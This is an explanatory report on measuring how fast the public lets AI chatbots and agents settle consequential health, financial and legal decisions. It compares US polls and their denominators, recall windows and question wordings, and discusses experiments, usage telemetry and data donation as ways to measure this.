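# Measuring how fast the public delegates consequential decisions to AI

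## What counts as delegating a decision to AI?

Delegating a decision to AI means letting a chatbot's answer settle a choice, or letting an AI agent (software that can book, pay or file things for its user) carry the choice out. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (LLMs), about their symptoms, savings and legal disputes. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems reach more than a billion people a month. However, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that most studies deal with intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and that few observe people relying on an AI in a decision with real consequences. Regulators, doctors and judges who want to know when safeguards will be needed therefore have plenty of data on how many people consult AI, but little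 on how often its answers settle their decisions.

### From access to delegation

*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works up to 70 hours a week. She regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor or whether she can monitor it herself. Suppose someone in her position wakes up with a new pain in her side. There are several stages between having a phone within reach and letting an AI decide what to do about the pain, and researchers could count people at any of them.

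A person has access to AI if she can open a chatbot and knows how to use it. She is consulting it once she asks it about the decision, whatever happens next. Even consulting can be hard to classify, because many search engines now provide AI-written summaries, as KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, notes, and a person can therefore receive an AI's answer without meaning to ask for one.

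She then weighs the answer if she compares it with something else, such as how ill she feels or what happened last time. Most of this happens in her head. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest looking for outward signs of it: how long people spend on the options, whether they keep searching or seek a second opinion, and whether they are willing to justify the choice in their own words.

Acting means doing what the answer recommended, which in this example may well mean doing nothing. Acting is unchecked if she does it without consulting a professional, another person or another source.

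Acting on an AI's answer without checking it is usually the closest an outside observer can get to seeing delegation, but either can happen without the other. A woman who has already decided to stay at home, and asks a chatbot only for reassurance, acts without checking even though the AI didn't decide anything. Another might call a friend, hear that she should see a doctor, and follow the chatbot anyway. She checked, but the AI's answer still determined what she did. The difference is what each woman would have done without the answer, which pollsters can ask about directly. The survey in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) included people who skipped a provider they would otherwise have seen because of what an AI told them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno instead propose a behavioural test of whether people adopt the AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their earlier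 view or with an expert's.

Other researchers draw a similar line. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish consulting an AI, where the person keeps full control of the final decision, from delegating, where the person lets the AI's output stand. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) borrows a distinction from Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit between first-order decisions, such as whether to go to a clinic or rest at home, and second-order decisions about how to choose. Delegating is a second-order strategy, like following a rule or a routine, and people often choose such strategies before the situation arises. For example, someone who decides to ask ChatGPT about every minor ailment has made one decision that will shape many later ones.

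The last stage is the agent. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Zocdoc, an American scheduling company, now lets registered agents book or cancel doctors' appointments once the patient has consented. In Utah, Doctronic's agent handles prescription renewals for 192 drugs in a pilot programme. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a safeguard under which physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still involved during the pilot's first phase.

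An agent that books an appointment and a chatbot that talks someone out of one both involve delegation, but the user hands over different things. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates execution (how much of the task the AI performs) from collaboration (how far the person stays involved) and leadership (how far the AI directs the activity). A patient who tells an agent to find the earliest slot has handed over execution but kept the decision to go. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of authority and responsibility in its definition of delegation, so the booking would hardly qualify. Delegated tasks and delegated decisions therefore need separate counts. A decision to stay home is also harder to count than a booking because it leaves no record.

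A percentage for one stage is therefore a poor guide to the next. If 30 adults in 100 consult an AI about a symptom, the number who act on the answer could be 3 or 27, because the consulting figure only sets an upper limit. In an experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisors discussing everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep time for the children. They then asked which advisor, if any, the participants would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them in new tasks. Participants chose "none" 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting, a gap that a poll about consulting alone would miss. The size of the gap may not carry over to medicine, because the tasks were imagined and no one's health was at risk.

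### Which decisions are consequential

Most questions people ask chatbots are about things that don't need oversight. A consequential decision is a choice about health, money or legal standing that is harmful or hard to undo if it turns out wrong. Whether a choice qualifies depends on how reversible it is, how large the loss could be, and who would bear it.

Reversibility matters because an irreversible step removes the option of waiting to learn more. *Metis AI* (2026) takes this argument from the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who compared such a step to exercising a financial option, which can be done only once. If the woman with a pain in her side makes an unnecessary appointment, she loses an afternoon. Staying at home is just as easy to reverse if the cause is a pulled muscle, but may be impossible to reverse if it is a burst appendix. The possibility of a burst appendix makes the decision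 consequential, and she has to decide without knowing which cause it is.

The size of the possible loss should also count, because irreversibility alone would include trivial decisions such as sending a clumsy birthday message. People's own caution is an uncertain guide to which decisions are consequential. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, participants reacted to the task framed as highest in stakes about as they did to the low-stakes tasks. They wanted to confirm a different action, which the researchers think stood out because it was irreversible or visible to others. The tasks differed in several ways, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated the cause.

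*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the same recommendation carries higher stakes for people with limited reserves and few other sources of advice. A bad tip that costs $500 might annoy one household but cause another to miss a rent payment. This complicates measurement, because two people can type identical words when only one of them faces a consequential decision. Scales based on conversation text, such as the one Shao, Zhao and colleagues applied to conversations with Claude in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), can rate how reversible, visible and damaging a task looks, but they don't measure the user's finances.

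The term "consequential decision" has a different meaning in American law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines it as a decision made about a consumer that concerns access to such things as jobs, loans, insurance or health care. The law takes effect in January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers a bank that uses software to turn down a mortgage application, but not a borrower who asks a chatbot whether to take the mortgage. It also exempts general chatbots as long as nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The records that Colorado will require companies to keep are therefore unlikely to help anyone count the choices people make for themselves.

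### Lab results, pension funds and lawsuits

Some requests are borderline under these definitions. A patient who asks a chatbot what a raised liver enzyme means is seeking information, and there is no decision to delegate yet. That changes if she cancels the follow-up test or stops taking a drug because the explanation sounded reassuring. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, asking for background is not necessarily delegation, but accepting the answer as the basis for action may be. Because the words in the chat are the same in both cases, a count based on them must include all such questions or exclude them all, and will misclassify some patients either way.

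A saver who asks a chatbot which of two pension funds to choose is asking about a consequential decision, even though many savers can switch funds later. Switching does not undo the years already spent in the worse fund, and small differences in growth compound. A lump sum that grows at 4.5% a year instead of 5% ends up about 13% smaller after 30 years. This is a large loss, and the saver who bears it may not notice it for decades. The saver delegates the decision if they pick a fund because the chatbot named it.

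Having a chatbot draft a court complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is harder to classify. The claimant has already decided to sue, but somebody still has to decide whom to sue, on what grounds and for how much, and a claimant who leaves out a claim until its deadline has passed may lose it for good. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a "ghost-writer", which determines what to say and produces the text, from an "editor", which revises a draft that already contains the substance. A claimant who supplies the grounds and asks for better prose has delegated very little, but one who describes a quarrel with a landlord and files whatever the chatbot writes has delegated several consequential decisions, and some of the burden falls on the landlord and the court.

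### People, decisions and rates

The amount of delegation can mean either the number of people who have ever delegated a consequential decision or the number of decisions delegated in a given period. If a hundred people each leave one decision a year to an AI, the yearly total is the same as if ten people each leave ten, but in the second case any errors are concentrated among a tenth as many people.

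The two counts also behave differently over time. The number of living people who have ever delegated a decision rarely falls, because anyone who has done it once stays in the count for life, and it cannot exceed the population. The number of decisions delegated can fall when people lose trust, or double in a year even if nobody new starts delegating. Speed is the change in either number per month or year, and its units can be ambiguous. A rise from 10% to 12% of adults can correctly be described as an increase of two percentage points or as 20% growth.

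### The instruments

No single data source tracks a person from gaining access to AI to the outcome of a decision. Public records, such as court filings, show the final act but seldom the AI conversation that led to it, and they exist only for decisions that pass through an institution.

Experiments can observe people weighing an AI's answer and acting on it, because the researcher controls the answer and watches what the participant does with it. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI of fixed accuracy and recorded in each of 7,200 trials whether the person accepted its output or acted independently. That control made the experiment less realistic, since the tasks were grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and participants who wrongly trusted the AI did not lose any savings.

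Usage records, also called telemetry, are the data an AI company holds on real conversations with its product. They cover consulting and any weighing that takes place in the chat, but they stop when the user closes the window. There are far too many conversations for people to read, so researchers use a classifier, an AI model that reads each one and sorts it into categories. The one built by Cheng and colleagues separates requests for a decision ("What should my fitness goals be?") from requests for help in deciding ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). As a check, two people labelled 219 of the same messages by hand. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Each person scored above 0.65 with the AI, and the two scored 0.67 with each other, so the classifier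 did about as well as a human on a task where humans often differ. Because it labels only the request, readers can infer too much from its results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) codes "What should I actually do?" as delegating the decision, though the person who typed it may have ignored the reply.

In a data donation study, people hand over their own chat histories for analysis. Researchers can follow the same person over several years and also ask them questions, which a company's records rarely allow. The weakness is in who takes part. Of 932 people who started the survey for Cheng and colleagues' study, 139 met the criteria, which included regular personal use of ChatGPT or Claude, and 52 finished.

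Polls are the only instrument that reaches people who never use AI. They can cover every stage, if respondents remember what they did and admit to it. Their accuracy also depends heavily on how the pollster finds respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for example from a list of home addresses, so that each person's chance of selection is known. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, usually paid, who signed up online. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on bogus respondents explains that some volunteers rush through for the reward and tend to answer "yes". Opt-in polls can still measure the broad opinions of all adults well, but they have produced bad estimates for young adults and for rare behaviours. For example, if 3% of people have really done something, and 5% of the sample are bogus respondents who claim to have done everything, the poll will report about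 8%. Probability polls can also be wrong if the pollster makes mistakes when weighting the answers to match the population.

A poll's result can also change with its denominator (the group the percentage is taken from) and its recall window (the period the question covers), even when behaviour doesn't. KFF reports that 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, which is equivalent to 13% of all adults. Swenson and Sanders's article cites three polls with different recall windows. Gallup asked about the past 30 days, KFF about the past year, and Pew about getting health information from chatbots "at least sometimes". No fixed ratio converts one of these measures into another. Suppose that 5% of adults leave a health decision to an AI in any given month. The yearly figure is also 5% if they are the same people every month, but 46% if each month's 5%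 is a fresh random draw.

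## How many people ask AI about their health?

Roughly a quarter to a third of American adults ask AI about their health, and the share has grown quickly since 2024. The survey evidence is better here than for money or law, because three organisations have polled probability samples on the subject and one of them, KFF, has asked the same question twice. *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024) reports KFF's first result. Pew Research Center published two reports in 2026. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues) compares chatbots with other sources of health information, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam) describes what people use them for. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese)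 reports a poll by Gallup and West Health, a family of health nonprofits.

Every result in the table is a share of all adults. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll | Field dates | Sample | Question | Recall window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, Presiado and colleagues | June 3–24, 2024 | 2,428 | How often, if at all, respondents use AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice" | None; answers run from "every day" to "never" | 17% at least monthly |
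| Pew, Pasquini and colleagues | October 20–26, 2025 | 5,111 | How often respondents get health information from AI chatbots | None | 22% at least sometimes |
| Gallup, Raynes and Maese | October 27–December 22, 2025 | 5,660 | Whether respondents have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | Not stated for this figure; follow-up questions cover the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | February 24–March 2, 2026 | 1,343 | Whether respondents have sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from AI | Past year | 32% (physical 29%, mental 16%) |
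| KFF | May 7–31, 2026 | 2,480 | Same as June 2024 | None | 29% at least monthly |
| Pew, Kikuchi and colleagues | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | Whether respondents "ever use AI chatbots" for each of eight health reasons | None | 34% for at least one reason; 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor |

KFF contacted randomly chosen addresses and prepaid mobile numbers for its two monthly figures. Pew and Gallup used panels, which are groups of people recruited at random and surveyed repeatedly. KFF's poll of February and March 2026 combined a panel with prepaid numbers. All six polls cover only the United States, where seeing a doctor can be expensive, so the reasons people give may not hold in countries with free care.

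### What the Gallup figure measures

The Gallup result is harder to interpret than the others because it is unclear what period it covers. Swenson and Sanders reported that about a quarter of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days. But Raynes and Maese give no period for their 25%, and mention 30 days only when describing how "recent users" answered follow-up questions.

Three figures suggest that these recent users make up closer to 40% of adults. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,407 answers to one of the follow-up questions, or 43% of everyone surveyed, before any weighting. Raynes and Maese convert 14% of recent users into 14 million people, which implies about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults, whereas West Health equates one in four adults with 66 million. West Health also reports that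 58% of recent users asked about physical symptoms, and West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* puts the figure at 23% of respondents. If that 23% is a share of all adults, recent users make up about 40% of adults.

The number of people who used AI for health last month can't exceed the number who have ever done so, so respondents must have understood the questions differently, or Gallup must have asked different groups. Perhaps people who read an AI summary above their search results don't think of this as using AI for health until they are asked about such summaries. Gallup did mention them in its follow-up questions, and 55% of recent users said they had used AI inside a web search, compared with 61% who had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The 25% is probably best treated as a low estimate, not a monthly rate.

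### Growth since 2024

Only KFF has measured the same thing twice. The share of adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, and the comparison looks sound. KFF marks changes to its questions with footnotes, and the neighbouring question about social media has one but the AI question doesn't. Both polls reached people in the same two ways, offered interviews online and by phone in English and Spanish, and had samples of similar size. In 2026 KFF paid most respondents $15, up from $10, and also weighted the answers by how people remembered voting in the 2024 election, but neither change seems likely to explain a 12-point rise.

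Chance could explain part of the rise. Each figure has a margin of sampling error of three percentage points. For the difference between two independent polls, the margin is the square root of 3² + 3², or about four points, so the true rise is probably between 8 and 16 points.

The monthly figure captures only about half of the change. The share of adults who never ask AI about health fell from 63% to 41%. Occasional use rose most, from 19% to 31%, while weekly use rose from 7% to 13%, monthly use from 4% to 9%, and daily use from 6% to 7%. KFF interviewed different people each time, so nobody can trace who moved between groups.

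Those occasional users matter for measuring delegation because how often people ask is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Someone who asks a chatbot about a worrying symptom twice a year may bring it more consequential decisions than someone who asks about calories every morning. Nutrition and exercise were the most common topic among Gallup's recent users, at 59%, just ahead of physical symptoms.

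About 60% of adults in May 2026 said they asked AI about their health at least occasionally. Some ten weeks earlier, only 32% had told KFF that they had sought health information from AI in the past year. New users can explain little of the difference. Some people probably choose "occasionally" when it is offered as an answer but would not mention AI when asked where they had sought advice. Pew's figures of 22% in October 2025 and 34% in June 2026 do not show a trend either, because the questions differed. The first figure counts people who use chatbots at least sometimes, and the second counts anyone who ever uses them for one of eight listed reasons.

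Use of chatbots for any purpose has grown over a similar period. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. In West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used*, a similar share of respondents, 51%, had used a general chatbot. The two pollsters therefore seem to reach similar populations, and the gaps between their health figures probably come more from the questions they asked than from their samples.

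### What people ask about

KFF and Pew each asked about particular uses, four of which are similar enough to compare. KFF's figures cover physical health in the past year, while Pew's cover anything a person ever uses a chatbot for.

| Use | KFF, February–March 2026 | Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms (KFF includes general information about conditions) | 27% of adults | 25% of adults |
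| Lab results (KFF includes other tests and diagnoses) | 19% | 20% |
| Treatments | 19% | 22% |
| Whether to see a doctor | 16% | 15% |

No pair differs by more than three points, though the overall figures can be far apart. People may find it easier to remember a specific use, such as asking about a blood test, than to say how often they look for "health information".

The last row matters most for delegation, because deciding whether to see a doctor can be consequential. About 15% of adults, or roughly 40 million people, have consulted AI about that decision, but the figure doesn't show how many let the AI's answer determine what they did. In KFF's poll, 7% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, though some of them may also be among the 16% who asked about seeing a doctor.

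Fewer people use AI for mental health than for physical health. KFF found that 16% had used it for mental health in the past year. In February 2026, one in ten adults told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support, a narrower category.

### Age and attitudes

Use falls with age, slowly at first and then steeply. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for at least one of the study's eight reasons, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64, and 17% of those 65 and over. Younger adults were already more likely to ask AI about health in June 2024, when a quarter of those under 30 did so at least monthly.

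Age makes more difference to whether people ask AI about mental health than about physical health. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had asked AI about mental health in the past year, against 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and over. For physical health, the figure was 36% for adults under 30, not far above the 29% for all adults. It is less clear whether adults under 30 use AI for health more than those aged 30 to 49. In May 2026, KFF found that such use was common in both groups, and that the under-30s leaned more towards social media. The margin of error for the youngest group was seven points, too wide to say with confidence that the two groups differed.

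People's use of chatbots for health varies even more with their attitude to AI than with their age. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who feel more excited than concerned about the spread of AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned. Excitement may lead people to try a chatbot, or a good experience with one may make them more excited. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

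### Doctors, search engines and AI

AI is still far behind doctors and search engines as a source of health information. In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a health professional in the past year, 68% from a search engine and 32% from AI. The order was similar in Pew's survey of October 2025, where about 85% of adults said they got health information from health care providers at least sometimes, according to Swenson and Sanders. The figures were 66% for people with similar health experiences, 36% for social media and 22% for chatbots, according to Pew Research Center. Chatbots came last of the seven sources in that survey, and only 7% of adults used them often or extremely often, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*.

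By 2026, AI had roughly caught up with social media as a source of health information in KFF's polls. In May, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, and 31% used social media.

It is hard to separate AI use from web search, however. Among Gallup's recent users, 61% had used a general chatbot and 55% had used AI inside a web search, so some had used both. Up to 39% had used no general chatbot, and a poll that asks only about chatbots could miss them. Part of the growth since 2024 may therefore come from search engines adding AI to their results. Presiado and colleagues warned in 2024 that their figures might miss people who were using AI on search engines and social media without knowing it.

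### Income and cost

Poorer users are much more likely to cite cost as a reason for asking AI about their health. KFF found that 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, compared with 19% of all users. In West Health's survey, 32% of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that the use of chatbots for health rises with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 33% of middle-income adults and 48% of upper-income adults.

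The two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. The cost figures are shares of people who already use AI for health, while Pew's figures are shares of everyone in an income group. At Pew's rates, 28 of every 100 lower-income adults and 48 of every 100 upper-income adults use chatbots for health. If West Health's cost figures apply to them, about nine of the 28 turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, but only one of the 48 did. This is a rough illustration, since West Health's two income bands are more extreme than Pew's.

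Wealthier adults probably use chatbots more for health because they use chatbots more in general. Kikuchi and colleagues report that the demographic pattern for health use resembles that for chatbot use overall. They also found that college graduates are about twice as likely to use chatbots for health as people with no education beyond high school (44% vs. 23%). But the size of the income gap is uncertain. In May 2026, KFF found that about three in ten adults in every income and education group asked AI about health at least monthly, though the report's summary describes use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education.

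KFF points out that young adults tend to have lower incomes and are less likely to have health insurance, so some of what looks like an effect of income may be an effect of age. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. KFF also found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it found no such gap for physical health.

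People who cite cost also have different motives. In Pew's June survey, 22% of adults used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, which is about two-thirds of all chatbot health users. West Health found that 27% of recent users didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to. Many people who like a free answer could still afford a doctor. Those who couldn't are a minority of users, but they are the least able to check the answer with a professional, and a national total doesn't show how many of them there are.

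### Trust and helpfulness

Most users are satisfied but not enthusiastic. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% call it somewhat helpful. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. People who don't use AI for health are less persuaded, and in an online YouGov survey of 2,494 adults in July 2026, a third of all respondents saw no advantage in using it for health information.

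Estimates of trust vary more. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trust it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. Among Gallup's recent users, 33% trust its accuracy, including 4% who trust it strongly. Gallup also offered the answer "neither trust nor distrust", which a third of them chose. Another 34% said they distrust the information, although they had asked for it within the past month. Of the same users, 11% said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

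People can find a source useful without trusting it if they believe they can spot its mistakes. In a May 2026 KFF survey, 69% of people who asked AI about health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true. Among people who asked occasionally or never, 51% were confident, though KFF did not test either group's ability.

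## Why do polls on AI and money give such different numbers?

Health polls agree fairly closely once the questions match, but polls about money do not. Published estimates of the share of people who ask AI about their finances range from under one-fifth to two-thirds. Growth in use can't explain a gap that wide, because most of the pollsters surveyed people within about a year of one another.

The lowest estimate is 18%, which Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports from a Gallup poll for Edward Jones, a brokerage that sells human advice. El Issa and Renter's *Data*, for the personal finance site NerdWallet, reports 26%. The market research firm J.D. Power has published several figures, including 51% in *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025) and a later 40%, cited in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should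 you trust them?* *AI Financial Advice*, by the academics Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), reports 48% among volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The accounting and consulting firm EY reports 49% across 23 countries in *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026). Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance* gives the comparison site BestMoney's figure as 58%. The highest figure, 66%, is in the Miami Herald's *The rise of fin-AI*, an article that the personal finance company Intuit Credit Karma produced.

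Words in quotation marks come from the published reports, which don't always reproduce the question in full.

| Sponsor and source | Result | Share of whom | Recall window | What people used AI for | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Jones and Gallup, Kemp | 18% | Adults who sought financial guidance | Past year | "financial guidance" | 5,075 aged 21 and over, probability panel, March–April 2026 |
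| NerdWallet, El Issa and Renter | 26% | All adults | None | "answers to personal finance questions" | 2,003, online, June 2026 |
| J.D. Power, Michigan Public | 40% | All respondents | 3 months | Help managing their finances | 4,000 |
| Academic, Choukhmane and colleagues | 48% | All respondents | 3 months | "financial advice or information" | 952 Prolific volunteers |
| EY | 49% | All respondents in 23 countries | 6 months | "to support savings and investment decisions" | More than 18,000, quotas |
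| J.D. Power | 51% | Described as consumers, probably AI users | 3 months | "financial advice or information" | 4,000, July 2025 |
| BestMoney, Financial Planning | 58% | All respondents | None | "information or guidance" | 1,252 Prolific volunteers, November 2025 |
| Intuit Credit Karma, Miami Herald | 66% | People who have used generative AI | None | "financial advice" | 1,019, online, August 2025 |

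### One in five of whom?

Several of these percentages have different denominators, which journalists and sponsors often overlook. In August 2026 Fortune ran an Associated Press story on the Gallup poll, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026). The text correctly reports that about one in five Americans *who had sought financial advice in the past year* turned to AI, but the headline applies the figure to all Americans. Other outlets made the same mistake. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) reports "about 20% of Americans", and InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) reports 18% of US adults.

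According to Kemp's figures, three-quarters of Americans had sought guidance from at least one source, and 18% of those had used AI. That makes 13.5% of all adults (0.75 × 0.18), or between 13% and 14% allowing for rounding in the two inputs. The headline figure is therefore about 50% too high. It is roughly right for Gen Z adults, since 81% of them sought guidance and about a quarter of those used AI, which makes 20%. The same calculation gives 5% for baby boomers.

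J.D. Power's 51% probably needs a larger correction. The company describes it as a share of consumers, but 51% is also the share who said they used AI tools to find information or answer questions at all. If both figures covered all consumers, practically every AI user would have asked AI about money within three months. J.D. Power also found that 72% of respondents used AI for banking and financial services at least occasionally. That can hardly be a share of everyone when only 51% use AI, so the company almost certainly put that question to AI users alone. If it did the same with the question about financial advice, the share of all consumers is 51% of 51%, or 26%, which is NerdWallet's figure.

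The larger number has been repeated anyway. J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* gives it as "more than half" of consumers, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite the company when they write that around half of American and British adults use AI for financial guidance.

Credit Karma's 66% is easier to convert to a share of all adults because its denominator is clearly stated. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) found, in a probability sample of 4,073, that 55% of adults had prompted an AI tool in the three months before September and October 2025. Two-thirds of that is about 36% of all adults, or somewhat more if many people had tried AI earlier and stopped. By the same benchmark, the 48% from Prolific looks high as a national estimate, since it would mean that nearly nine in ten recent AI users had asked about money.

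BestMoney's 58% seems to be a share of everyone it surveyed, but some of the percentages published alongside it aren't. Financial Planning reports that half of respondents use AI for financial advice some of the time, 29% most of the time, 7% all the time and 14% rarely. Those shares add up to 100% without including the 42% who had never asked AI, so they must describe users only.

When every American figure uses the same denominator, the estimates are 13.5% from Gallup, about 26% from NerdWallet and J.D. Power's 2025 survey, about 36% from Credit Karma, 40% from J.D. Power's later survey, and 48% and 58% from the two Prolific samples. Different denominators account for much of the disagreement, but the highest estimate is still four times the lowest.

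### The past week and the past year

The poll with the longest stated recall window has the lowest result, although a longer window should produce a higher figure. El Issa and Renter report that 49% of the AI users in NerdWallet's poll had asked AI a money question in the past week, which comes to 13% of all adults. About the same share of Americans told Gallup that they had done so in the past year.

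Canadian polls differ even when they cover the same period. Gallup's figures imply that about 14% of Canadian adults used AI for financial guidance in the past year (21% of the nearly seven in ten who sought any). J.D. Power (2026) reports that 41% of Canadians used it in the past year to seek information about their personal finances. Even if that 41% is a share of only the 64% who had used AI, it equals 26% of all respondents, nearly twice Gallup's figure.

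Time windows do matter in other ways. People tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so answers to a question about the past three months will include some conversations from five months ago. Questions with no window, like NerdWallet's or BestMoney's, are less useful for tracking change because the number of people who have ever done something can hardly fall.

### "Advice", "information" and lists

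Gallup counted people who sought "guidance", whereas J.D. Power, like Choukhmane and colleagues, counted "advice or information". Someone who asks a chatbot what an index fund is has received information but may not think of it as guidance. Such questions are common. In J.D. Power's survey, general financial education tied with investing at 36% among the topics people said they had raised with AI, behind saving and credit. The narrower word, "guidance", is better for measuring delegation, because someone who asks for a definition hasn't yet left any decision to the AI. The size of the wording's effect is unknown, but a pollster could measure it by putting each version to a random half of the same sample.

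The format of the question probably matters as much. Gallup's respondents could name AI as one source among many, including relatives, financial advisers and "their own internet research", which 73% of guidance-seekers chose. Someone who had asked ChatGPT a question could reasonably have counted that as internet research and not named AI as well. A direct question about AI doesn't offer that alternative, and it also reminds people of uses they might have forgotten.

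Lists can also push a total up. FinTech Global's *AI adoption in financial services accelerates globally* (2026) reports that, in EY's survey, 21% had used AI agents for product recommendations and 18% had used AI for budgeting, household finances and trading support. Each figure is less than half of the 49% headline. A total that counts anyone who did at least one thing on a list will exceed the figure for every item, and it grows as the list gets longer. Averaging across the list gives a lower number. Oliver Wyman's *How Consumers Use AI To Achieve Financial Goals* found that 21% turn to AI "on average across all needs". If a survey lists five needs and a different fifth of the public uses AI for each, the average is 20% even though everybody uses AI for something.

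Credit Karma's survey used both formats, but the gap between its two results may come from different denominators. Asked directly, 66% of generative AI users said they had sought financial advice from it, while finance scored 41% in a ranking of what people use generative AI for. The article doesn't give the denominator of the 41%. If it is a share of all adults, and 62% of adults had used generative AI, the two results agree, because 66% of 62% is about 41%.

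AI answers inside search engines may also explain some of the difference. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, while 49% use chatbots. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and another 10% aren't sure whether they have read one. The people in Gallup's poll who did research on the internet make up about 55% of adults. If 60% of them read an AI summary while looking into a money question, that alone would be 33% of adults, far more than the 13.5% who said they had used AI. NerdWallet's question about chatbots excludes people who only read these summaries, while respondents could interpret J.D. Power's phrase, "an AI tool", either way.

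Pollsters get inconsistent results for older sources of advice too. Gallup's figures imply that at most 44% of adults turned to family or friends, while J.D. Power's White reports 54%. The gap is wider for financial professionals, at about 24% of adults in Gallup's poll and 63% of respondents in *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?*, an experimental study by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. People are unlikely to be confused about whether they have spoken to a financial adviser, so much of the disagreement must come from how pollsters ask about advice in general.

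### When the question changes

The best evidence on how wording affects results comes from long-running surveys that changed their questions. Until 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about AI chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In February 2026, it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. The rise in chatbot use from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 therefore spans two versions of the question, as Gottfried and colleagues disclose in a footnote.

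The two changes probably bias the measured rise in opposite directions. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and lost interest could say yes to the old wording and no to the new one, which would make the rise look too small. Asking everyone has the opposite effect, because in 2024 Pew counted the 28% of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users, though some of them may have used Copilot without knowing the word "chatbot". If one in ten of that group had, the 2024 figure should have been about 36% instead of 33%, a small correction to a 16-point rise.

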